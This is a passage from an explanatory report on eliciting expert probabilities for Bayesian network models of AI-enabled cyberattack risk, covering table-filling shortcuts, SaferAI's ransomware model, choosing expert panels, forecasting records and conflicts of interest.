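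Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, tested an interpolation method called InterBeta, which also handles nodes with several ordered states. The expert gives a probability for each state in the best and worst cases, names the most important parent, and rates the others against it (for example, "80 percent as important"). The software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve defined by two numbers called alpha and beta, to each extreme case. It then interpolates those two numbers. In an example about households' food supply, the best case has an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 1.2, and the worst case has 1.6 and 0.9. A row with a weight of 0.85 gets:

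alpha = 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.75

beta = 0.85 × 1.2 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 1.155

Cutting the resulting curve into equal slices gives a probability for each state.

InterBeta can also combine the parents' weights with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A single parent in its worst state then reduces the row's weight to zero. In the two-ability example, this would give 0.20 for a system with only one ability, close to the expert's 0.22. For more complicated interactions, Barons and colleagues recommend giving every row its own weight, which saves no questions if the node has only two states.

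An older method, Cain's calculator, uses the two extreme rows and one more row for each change in a single parent's state. With five yes-or-no parents, the expert fills in seven rows and the calculator interpolates the other 25. It captures each parent's separate effect accurately, but only estimates the effect of changing several at once.

Das's weighted-sum algorithm avoids questions about implausible combinations. For each state of each parent, the expert imagines the other parents in the states that usually accompany it, and gives a distribution for the child. The algorithm fills any row by averaging the distributions for its parents' states, using the parents' weights:

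P(child | row) = w1 × P(child | usual case for parent 1's state) + w2 × P(child | usual case for parent 2's state) + …

If the parents' states match up, so that high training usually goes with high morale and good management, the expert still needs to give only five distributions for five parents with five states each. For yes-or-no nodes that match up this way, the algorithm gives the same results as the simple interpolation above.

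The averages can look odd. In Das's example, a company with very high morale, very low training and very poor management has a 40 percent chance of very high efficiency, a 40 percent chance of very low efficiency and a 3 percent chance of average efficiency. Das considers this a fair picture of a confusing situation, but a company like this might well perform somewhere in between. Das also argues that there is seldom another table to check the results against, and defends the algorithm with a geometric proof that it mirrors how experts adjust from familiar cases. Such a proof can't show that the experts' judgment is accurate.

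### Ranked nodes

Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero (2007), in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, proposed a method for nodes with ordered states that needs even fewer numbers. Each state occupies an equal slice of a scale from 0 to 1, so "very low" runs from 0 to 0.2 and "very high" from 0.8 to 1. The expert gives each parent a weight and says how much uncertainty about the child remains once the parents are known. The child's probabilities come from a bell-shaped normal curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose center is the weighted average of the parents' positions:

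center = (w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + …) / (w1 + w2 + …)

Suppose the damage from an attack depends on how far the attackers spread, with a weight of 2, and on how poor the company's backups are, with a weight of 1. The attackers have spread very far (0.9), but the backups are excellent (0.1, because a lower number means better backups). The center is 0.63. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is 58 percent that the damage is high, 36 percent that it is medium, 5 percent that it is very high and 1 percent that it is low.

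A weighted average would fail for abilities that are dangerous only together. Fenton and colleagues met the same problem when experts told them that a shortage of either good staff or effort ruins software testing. They used a weighted minimum, which keeps the child close to its lowest parent. They also offer a weighted maximum and a mixture of the plain minimum and maximum. Laitila and Virtanen (2022) say in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks with ranked nodes* that choosing among the four functions and finding suitable weights can take a lot of trial and error. They propose asking the expert for the child's two most likely states in a few extreme situations and having a program find the functions and weights that fit.

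Ranked nodes can represent only distributions with a single peak. If one attack in ten costs far more than the rest, as in an earlier example, a ranked node for the loss would either miss the expensive attacks or assign much of the probability to losses in between, which never occur.

The table below compares how many numbers each method needs. Most of the counts for the larger case come from Laitila and Virtanen. Das's figures assume that the parents' states match up.

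| Method | Five yes-or-no parents, yes-or-no child | Three parents and child with five states each |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 32 | 500 |
| Noisy-OR or noisy-MAX, with a leak | 6 | 52 |
| Cain's calculator | 7 | About 50 |
| Das's weighted sum | 7 | 23 |
| InterBeta with a weight for each parent | 7 | 11 |
| Ranked nodes | 6 | 4 |

Asking fewer questions does not always mean less work for the expert, because weights can be harder to judge than probabilities. People can compare a probability with cases they remember, but a weight of 0.6 has no meaning outside the formula that uses it.

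### How well the shortcuts reproduce full tables

Researchers usually test these methods by checking how closely each one reproduces a table that experts filled in completely. This measures agreement with the experts' table, which may be wrong.

Henrion's network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees had about 30 nodes and relied on one plant pathologist. For one node with three causes, a noisy-OR with four numbers nearly matched the eight probabilities the pathologist had given. With two of the causes present, it gave 0.91 where the pathologist had said 0.90. For another node, five numbers replaced 18, and the largest error was 0.15. An error of that size would matter in the extortion model, where raising the chance of access from 0.20 to 0.35 adds $13.5 million a year.

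Noisy-OR doesn't suit every table. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, cite a study of three existing networks in which noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables well in two of them. They also describe a swine fever detection network in which noisy-OR only reduced the count from 470 numbers to 348. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* notes that there is little evidence about how the method affects a network's final output, which is what a risk assessor cares about. Some evidence suggests that the shorter questions are easier to answer well. Fenton and colleagues mention an experiment in which people did better when asked for noisy-OR numbers than for a complete table, although the situation in that experiment did follow the noisy-OR pattern.

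Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta on a food security table from five experts and a honey bee table from ten. They measured the gap between the original and interpolated tables by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. A divergence of 0.05 on a single yes-or-no row is roughly the gap between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.35. With a weight for each parent, the divergence for food security was between 0.05 and 0.13, depending on the expert. For honey bees, using the geometric mean, it was between 0.001 and 0.017. Cain's calculator did about as well on honey bees, but that table has only eight rows, and the calculator takes five of them directly from the expert.

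Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta, ranked nodes and a third method, functional interpolation, on 34 expert tables and many simulated ones. InterBeta with parent weights performed best overall. The evidence covers few subjects, because sixteen of the expert tables came from a network about polar bears and the others were different experts' versions of the same food security and honey bee tables. In both studies, the researchers derived the shortcut's inputs from the completed table, and Blomaard and colleagues used a program to find the inputs that fitted best. Experts who had to state the weights themselves would probably do worse.

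*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) evaluated five methods for filling the tables in models of human error. According to Blomaard and colleagues, functional interpolation handled strong influences and uncertainty best but needed more answers, while Cain's calculator and two other methods had trouble representing the joint influence of several factors. A model of AI misuse is likely to contain such joint influences, since an attack usually requires several skills.

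Experts can also correct a table after a formula has filled it in. Barons and colleagues warn, from experience with an earlier method, that people mostly accept the numbers they are shown because they are short of time or unsure of their own views. An analyst who wants real corrections should ask the expert for a few rows before showing them the completed table.

### SaferAI's shortcut for chains of steps

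SaferAI avoids large tables by treating every step of an attack as necessary. In a chain of ten steps, the table for the tenth has 512 rows, one for each pattern of success and failure in the first nine, and the ten tables together have 1,023. But as in the extortion table, only one row in each matters for the total, the one in which all the earlier steps succeeded. With T for the AI system's test score, the chain rule gives:

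P(attack succeeds | T) = P(S1 | T) × P(S2 | S1, T) × … × P(S10 | S1, …, S9, T)

Ten questions therefore replace 1,023 at each level of AI capability.

Because SaferAI's questions mention only the preceding step, the last factor becomes P(S10 | S9, T). This shortcut is sure to give the same total only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones provide no further information. Murray and colleagues call it equivalent for the total because every step is necessary for the attack, but that isn't sufficient. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the shortcut roughly halved the estimate for ten steps, but with three steps it gives 0.34 instead of 0.37. Including the test score accounts for dependence that comes from the AI system's abilities, but not from the attackers' skill. The analyst could instead ask about a step "given that everything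 before it has worked," which adds no questions and doesn't require the expert to picture each step.

Other questions would require the rows that SaferAI leaves out. Suppose an attack requires both stealing data and disabling backups. Experts say that attackers steal data half the time and, when they do, disable the backups 60 percent of the time. The attack then succeeds 30 percent of the time, whatever the attackers do when the theft fails. But an investigator who finds the backups disabled cannot use the model to estimate the chance that data were stolen. That chance is 100 percent if attackers who fail to steal data never disable backups, and 38 percent if they always do.

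SaferAI also asks for a single probability when attackers use the same tactic several times. For example, attackers might have to move between machines three times, with a 0.8 chance of success each time. The combined probability is 0.51 if the attempts are independent and 0.80 if a method that works once always works again. The expert has to estimate this combined probability without a formula.

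#### Setting the leak to zero

When attackers have several ways to complete a step, SaferAI combines them with an OR gate, which is a noisy-OR without a leak. If attackers can try only one, it uses a CHOICE gate instead. For two techniques with success chances of 0.2 and 0.3, the OR gate gives 0.44, and the CHOICE gate gives 0.25 if attackers are equally likely to pick either.

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may not have listed every route. With a leak of 0.05, the OR gate would have given 0.468, so leaving it out lowers the probability of this step, and the yearly total, by 6 percent. Leaving it out of three such steps would lower the total by 17 percent. The effect is larger when the listed routes are unlikely to work. With two techniques at 0.05 each, leaving out a leak of 0.05 lowers the step's probability by almost a third,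 from 0.14 to 0.10. The problem mostly disappears when the probability for the whole step comes from incident records, since these include attacks by every route.

An AND gate without a leak can underestimate or overestimate the number of successful attacks. Some attacks succeed even though a supposedly necessary step fails, and counting them in the earlier example raised the yearly successes from 12 to 14. Other attacks fail even though every step succeeds. If this happened to one in ten of the attacks in which every step succeeds, the 12 successes would drop to about 11.

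Past attacks can provide a rough estimate of the leak for the baseline, but AI systems may open routes that no attacker has used. The leak therefore needs a separate estimate at each capability level, which adds five questions for every OR gate in a model with five levels.

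## Choosing which experts answer which questions

Even the short extortion model needs knowledge that no one person is likely to have. A specialist who tests company networks by breaking into them may have little idea how many criminal groups are active, and an insurer who knows what attacks cost may never have seen an AI system find a software flaw. A model of a biological attack would also need microbiologists and public health officials.

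The analyst can start by writing down, for each node, what someone would have to know to answer well, and then look for the people who know it. For the extortion model, the list might look like this:

| Node | Knowledge needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability in a given year | Test results, trends, developers' plans | AI evaluators, forecasters |
| Attempts per year | Criminal groups, their earnings, the effect of policing | Police analysts, criminologists, economists |
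| Access and spread | Attackers' methods, companies' defenses | Network testers, incident responders |
| Extortion | When victims pay, and what the law lets them pay | Ransom negotiators, lawyers |
| Loss per success | Costs of lost business, recovery and legal claims | Insurers, accountants |

AI could affect every row, so most of these people would also need to understand AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that only experts with both kinds of knowledge could give meaningful estimates, and that such people are even rarer than ordinary domain experts. Splitting the question between two specialists doesn't solve this problem. An AI evaluator can say which test tasks a system completes, and a network tester can say how often attackers get in today, but estimating the uplift requires knowing how the two are connected. The analyst can at least have an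 AI evaluator brief the network testers and answer their questions. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common in other fields.

### What passes from one panel to another

Knowledge about nuclear accidents was also divided among specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave different groups of issues to different expert panels for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants. One panel estimated the pressure an accident would create inside the containment building, and another estimated the pressure at which the building would fail. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as risk estimators, cites the Commission's 1990 work as an example of structured elicitation in a high-stakes field.

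The two panels could work separately because pressure has a unit, so a given figure meant the same thing to both. "Capable AI" has no unit, so two panels could interpret it differently. Criminologists might estimate the number of extortion attempts while network testers estimate the chance of access, both on the condition that "attackers have capable AI." The phrase could mean a modest system that anyone can download, which would bring in many new attackers but help each only a little, or a much stronger system that only a few groups can obtain. The chances of spreading and of extortion stay at 0.50 and 0.60, and the loss per success stays at $1.5 million.

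| System the criminologists imagine | System the testers imagine | Attempts | Chance of access | Successes | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, widespread | Modest, widespread | 500 | 0.24 | 36 | $54 million |
| Strong, scarce | Strong, scarce | 240 | 0.50 | 36 | $54 million |
| Modest, widespread | Strong, scarce | 500 | 0.50 | 75 | $112.5 million |
| Strong, scarce | Modest, widespread | 240 | 0.24 | 17 | $26 million |

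The expected loss is $54 million if both panels imagine the same system, whichever system that is, but the model gives about twice or half that figure if they imagine different ones. The $112.5 million figure describes an impossible scenario, in which only a few groups have the system and everyone uses it. A reviewer who checked each panel's answers separately would not notice the inconsistency.

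SaferAI's definitions prevent this mistake. Murray and colleagues tie each capability level to a test task and also assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of the system without being stopped by its safeguards, so no panel could imagine a scarce system. The definitions still leave some room for confusion because the ransomware model uses two tests. Some steps depend on Cybench and others on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For the "state of the art" setting, SaferAI used the Cybench result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55 percent) and the BountyBench result of OpenAI's Codex (12.5 percent). This is coherent if attackers use both systems, but two panels that each saw only one result might imagine very different attackers.

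Steps need equally exact definitions. Suppose that, of the 40 attackers who gain access, 20 reach a second machine and only 10 of those take control of the whole network. The network testers count all 20 as having spread, so they estimate that 50 percent of attackers who gain access spread. The ransom negotiators take "spread" to mean control of the whole network, and estimate that 60 percent of such attackers succeed. Multiplying these estimates, the model gives 12 successes. If the 10 attackers who reached only a second machine succeed 10 percent of the time, the true number is 7.

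Both panels should therefore receive the same written description of the condition, including the system's test results, who has it, what it costs and whether defenders have it too. The analyst can also check that the panels understand the condition the same way, for example by asking each how many of the 20 criminal groups in the example would have the system. If the criminologists answer 20 and the network testers answer 3, the analyst knows before multiplying their estimates that the panels have interpreted the condition differently.

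### One panel or several

SaferAI used a single panel for its ransomware model. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had a strong record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. All nine answered questions about every node, including the number of attackers and the financial damage. Murray and colleagues call them a convenience sample, meaning people they could get rather than a representative selection. Those who declined may, for instance, have had less free time or less faith in the exercise than those who accepted.

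SaferAI divided other parts of the work. Four cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds helped choose the nine scenarios, and one specialist with relevant knowledge reviewed each baseline model. SaferAI also brought in superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on resolved questions, to lead the panel's online discussion for the uplift estimates. They gave no estimates of their own, so the results did not depend on their knowledge of hacking.

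Separate panels would let experts answer only questions in their own field, but they are harder to recruit. If about one in five specialists accepts, as with SaferAI, three panels of nine would mean approaching about 129 people. Each expert would answer about a third as many questions, so the total number of answers would stay at 450. Dividing the existing nine experts into three panels would avoid the extra recruitment, but each number in the model would then depend on only three people.

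A single panel also keeps each expert's answers together. Someone who expects AI to help attackers a lot will probably give high values at several nodes, and SaferAI preserves this pattern by calculating the total risk from one expert's answers at a time. With separate panels, the analyst has to decide which criminologist's answers to combine with which network tester's.

The main drawback is that the experts have to answer some questions outside their field. The nine specialists disagreed widely about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the AI system in the question became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. This may be because quantities have no upper limit, but network specialists also probably know less about criminal markets and business losses than about the steps of an attack. Asking criminologists and insurers the same questions would help to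 separate the two explanations.

A single panel also doesn't ensure that everyone answers the same question. One of the nine experts gave a value for the case with AI assistance that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one node at every level of AI capability.

A compromise is to have one panel answer every question and ask a few outside specialists only about the nodes they know best. Insurers, for example, could estimate the loss. If their estimate is close to the panel's, the analyst can use the panel's answers for every node. If it is far from the panel's, the insurers' figure is probably better for that node.

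### How accurate each group has been

Superforecasters could also answer questions themselves. Some workshop participants thought superforecasters could match domain specialists on certain estimates. Jackson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI capability would help at a particular step of a cyberattack.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two groups on other questions. It gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have known answers. Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own fields,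 and both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
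| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are only four questions, and the same burst of progress probably explains all four results. The experts' advantage may come partly from a habit of expecting fast progress. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about clean hydrogen, which made them less accurate. The median expert expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

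Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula either. Anyone estimating future AI capability should therefore see the trend before giving an estimate and explain any departure from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel on AI, which surveys experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Experts and superforecasters gave similar early forecasts, although experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people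 working in industry or policy. For a node about AI progress, it may therefore matter little which of these groups an analyst recruits from.

However, groups that agree can all be wrong in the same direction. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

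In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Some errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

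The groups Todd ranks highest are those that expected AI to advance fastest, so slower progress would have favored the groups he ranks lowest. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in making optimistic forecasts. The ranking is good evidence that 2025 forecasts of AI capability were generally too low, but weaker evidence about which group will be most accurate next time.

### Which nodes the record bears on

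Nearly all of this evidence concerns one node in a risk model, AI capability. Suppose a new AI system would raise the chance of access from 0.20 to 0.30, and expected yearly losses from $18 million to $27 million. If the chance that such a system exists next year is 24.6 percent, the domain experts' average in the tournament, the expected loss for that year is $20.2 million. With the superforecasters' 9.7 percent, it is $18.9 million. Once the system exists, neither forecast matters, and the expected loss depends on the true chance of access. If that is 0.50 rather than 0.30, the expected loss is $45 million a year rather than $27 million.

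SaferAI's experts give estimates for each capability level without saying when AI will reach it, so a poor record at forecasting AI progress doesn't directly count against them, nor does a good record show that they can estimate the effects of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had no more than a few years' experience in AI. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for two of five capability tests and fairly close for two more. For Cybench, which SaferAI uses to define its capability levels, they expected a top score of 62 percent, but the actual top score was 82 percent.

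The same people did worse at forecasting the effects of AI outside tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had not expected AI to give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI notes that in another study, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this kind of help.

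These errors do not all point in one direction. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the technology but had been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. An analyst who raised every number in a model to correct for that underestimate would have made those two predictions worse.

Past accuracy is almost no help in choosing experts to estimate the most serious harms. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and few of them concern the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. For these nodes, an analyst has to choose experts mainly by their knowledge of attacks and losses, and by whether they can give reasons that other specialists can check.

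## Conflicts of interest and motivated estimates

The people who know most about a new AI system usually work for the company that wants to release it. Many of those who study its dangers work for organizations founded to reduce them. An analyst who chooses experts for their knowledge will therefore often choose people with a stake in the answer.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separate cognitive biases, which are faults in reasoning, from motivational biases, in which judgments shift with what people would like or fear to be true. The pull toward equal shares is a cognitive bias. Experts show motivational bias when they lower an estimate because a high one would delay a product, or raise one to be on the safe side. People can be unaware of a motivational bias. Software developers, for example, tend to underestimate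 how long a project will take even when they gain nothing by it. Showing experts the logic is enough to correct some cognitive errors, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class all motivational biases as hard to correct.

Small biases compound in a risk model. Suppose a cautious expert raises each of the five inputs to the extortion model by a fifth. No single figure would look odd to a reviewer (access goes from 0.20 to 0.24), but the expected loss rises from $18 million a year to about $45 million. An expert who lowers each input by a fifth gets about $6 million.

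### Who gains from which answer

Jackson and colleagues write that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Developers also have a reason not to disclose a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, since doing so may bring legal trouble. Safety organizations have an incentive to play up the risks, because their donors give out of worry. Security vendors also gain from alarm because they sell protection, and their reports supply some of the baseline figures in SaferAI's models.

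Officials could have reasons to estimate too high or too low. An official who calls a disaster unlikely will be blamed if it happens, but a government that wants a large AI industry may prefer low estimates. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works by consensus and has come under pressure from governments that favor low estimates. Forecasters also have reputations to protect. A forecast for 2100 won't hurt anyone's track record soon, but an unusual number can make a forecaster look foolish now, so the safest choice is to stay close to published figures.

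Some people at AI companies publicly give high estimates of risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25 percent. Such statements are evidence against the idea that people simply say what suits their employer, but they could also serve other interests, such as making a product seem powerful or attracting staff who care about safety. They are also only weak evidence that employees would be candid about how far their company's next model would raise the chance of access, because that estimate might delay a product and a general one doesn't.

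### Misstatement, selection and sincere belief

Suppose a developer's employee puts the chance of access with a new AI system at 0.22, and a safety researcher puts it at 0.44. The employee may privately believe 0.44 and say 0.22 to protect the release. But both may be sincere if the employee joined the company because AI never seemed very dangerous to them, while more worried people went to safety organizations. Or years at the company may have changed the employee's mind, so that they sincerely believe 0.22 but would have answered differently had they worked elsewhere. One of the two may also know more. Rewards for accuracy might discourage deliberate misstatement, but they give an expert who sincerely believes 0.22 no reason to change that estimate.

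Selection alone can produce large gaps between estimates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent on a similar question, which the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered before it began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the gap may also reflect slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

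Selection can also affect expert panels. About 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The meetups may have attracted people who were already worried, made attendees worried, or had nothing to do with the gap.

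*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment that isolated the effect of working for one side. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The researchers assigned the sides, whereas in a real trial lawyers can pick experts who already lean their way. Experts on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above roughly 80 percent of the defense experts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, says that most people in this work try to be objective and that not all of them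 showed the bias, but those who did were less objective than they thought.

### How much money changes expert votes

Medicine, unlike AI, has a long record of expert votes that researchers can compare with the experts' declared financial ties. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes on drugs by 1,379 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over 15 years. Compared with advisers who had no ties, those with ties only to the company behind a drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor. For those who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If advisers without ties were evenly split, these odds would correspond to about 60 and 83 percent voting in favor. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear difference from those without ties.

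These figures do not prove that the money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite doctors who already like its drugs onto its boards. An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), found that advisers with ties to a drug's competitors were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without such ties. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, though few meetings could be used to test this. General sympathy for the industry would explain the result about competitors better than calculated self-interest does.

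The evidence on clinical guidelines is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to make favorable recommendations, but the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69 includes no effect. An analyst who applied a standard correction to every expert with a financial tie would have little basis for choosing its size.

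### What differences by employer can show

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. The table shows average agreement with four of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
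| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In Field's survey, industry staff and academics gave similar answers, and the large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. Since most academics have no product to release, this suggests that commercial interest does not explain most of the disagreement. Industry staff were also the group that most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. However, the sample is small. Only about one in ten invitees replied, and they included at most ten or so safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship with which Field was affiliated.

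Affiliation also correlates with knowledge. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew such concepts least well, while safety researchers knew somewhat less about the standard methods of machine learning. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may look for the arguments, and comparing group averages can't settle this. Asking people the same questions before and after they change employers would be more informative.

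The professional groups in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* largely agreed in their forecasts of AI progress, so a forecaster's employer seems to matter little. The leaders of the top AI companies are the exception. They predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far sooner than most of the panel expects.

### Disclosure and exclusion

The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests and screens the declarations for conflicts. Such rules work only if people follow them. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* identified conflicts for 135 of 254 guideline authors, but only one of the 45 guidelines included a statement about them. Disclosure rules also need clear criteria. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the FDA has still not published how it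 decides whether an adviser has a conflict, more than 13 years after a law required guidance on this.

Even with full disclosure, readers can't know how far to adjust an estimate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They disclose that an Australian bank funded the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or analysis. They also acknowledge that some experts may work for organizations with a stake in AI, and argue that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limit the effect. Anonymity does remove the incentive to impress an employer. Averaging dilutes one person's bias, but not a bias that many of the experts share. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

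Excluding people with conflicts of interest can remove knowledge that a panel needs. One FDA panel considered a diabetes drug's effects on the heart without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that the FDA therefore grants waivers when its need for an adviser's expertise outweighs the conflict. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organizations that said they required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline for which most members disclosed payments or other ties to industry. For AI, a strict rule against conflicts would exclude most of the people who have worked with unreleased systems.

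### Balanced panels and separate roles

An analyst can instead include experts with opposing interests, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend. This works only if the biases roughly cancel, and the analyst has to decide what counts as balance. People included for balance can also have conflicts of interest. For example, some patient and consumer representatives on FDA panels are active in groups that drug companies help to fund (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*).

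Another approach is to let people with a conflict of interest supply evidence but not probabilities. In SSHAC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for earthquake hazard studies, resource experts present data, proponent experts argue for particular theories, and evaluators weigh both and provide the probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority can also hear from experts whose interests keep them off a panel. In the extortion model, a developer's staff could present test results and answer questions, while network testers without ties to the developer estimate the chance of access.

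The evidence can still be one-sided. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 43 percent of public speakers at FDA drug meetings had a conflict of interest, and most of those speakers supported approval. A developer could likewise present only the tests on which its system looked safe. Participants in the AI workshop wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's risk model with independent information. They also thought no organization should both audit a developer and sell it services. Jackson and colleagues list randomly assigning evaluators as a research topic because it would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

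### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which experts expect their best score when they state what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes 0.20 and says so expects a penalty of 0.16. Saying 0.10 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.17:

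0.20 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.80 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.17

If the expert loses $1,000 for each full point of penalty, this misstatement costs $10 on average. An employer's interest in a product release could easily outweigh that.

The rule also needs an outcome. A question about access "given an AI system that can complete a certain test task" has no outcome until such a system exists and someone has counted both the failed and the successful attacks. An expert who correctly predicted human extinction could not be rewarded, because no one would survive.

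Analysts can use hypothetical bets to check an estimate without needing an observed outcome. The analyst asks the expert for a median, then asks whether they would rather bet that the true value is above or below it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts strongly prefer one side and are then easily persuaded to move the median until they are indifferent. This can expose wishful thinking, but an expert who intends to mislead can claim to be indifferent.

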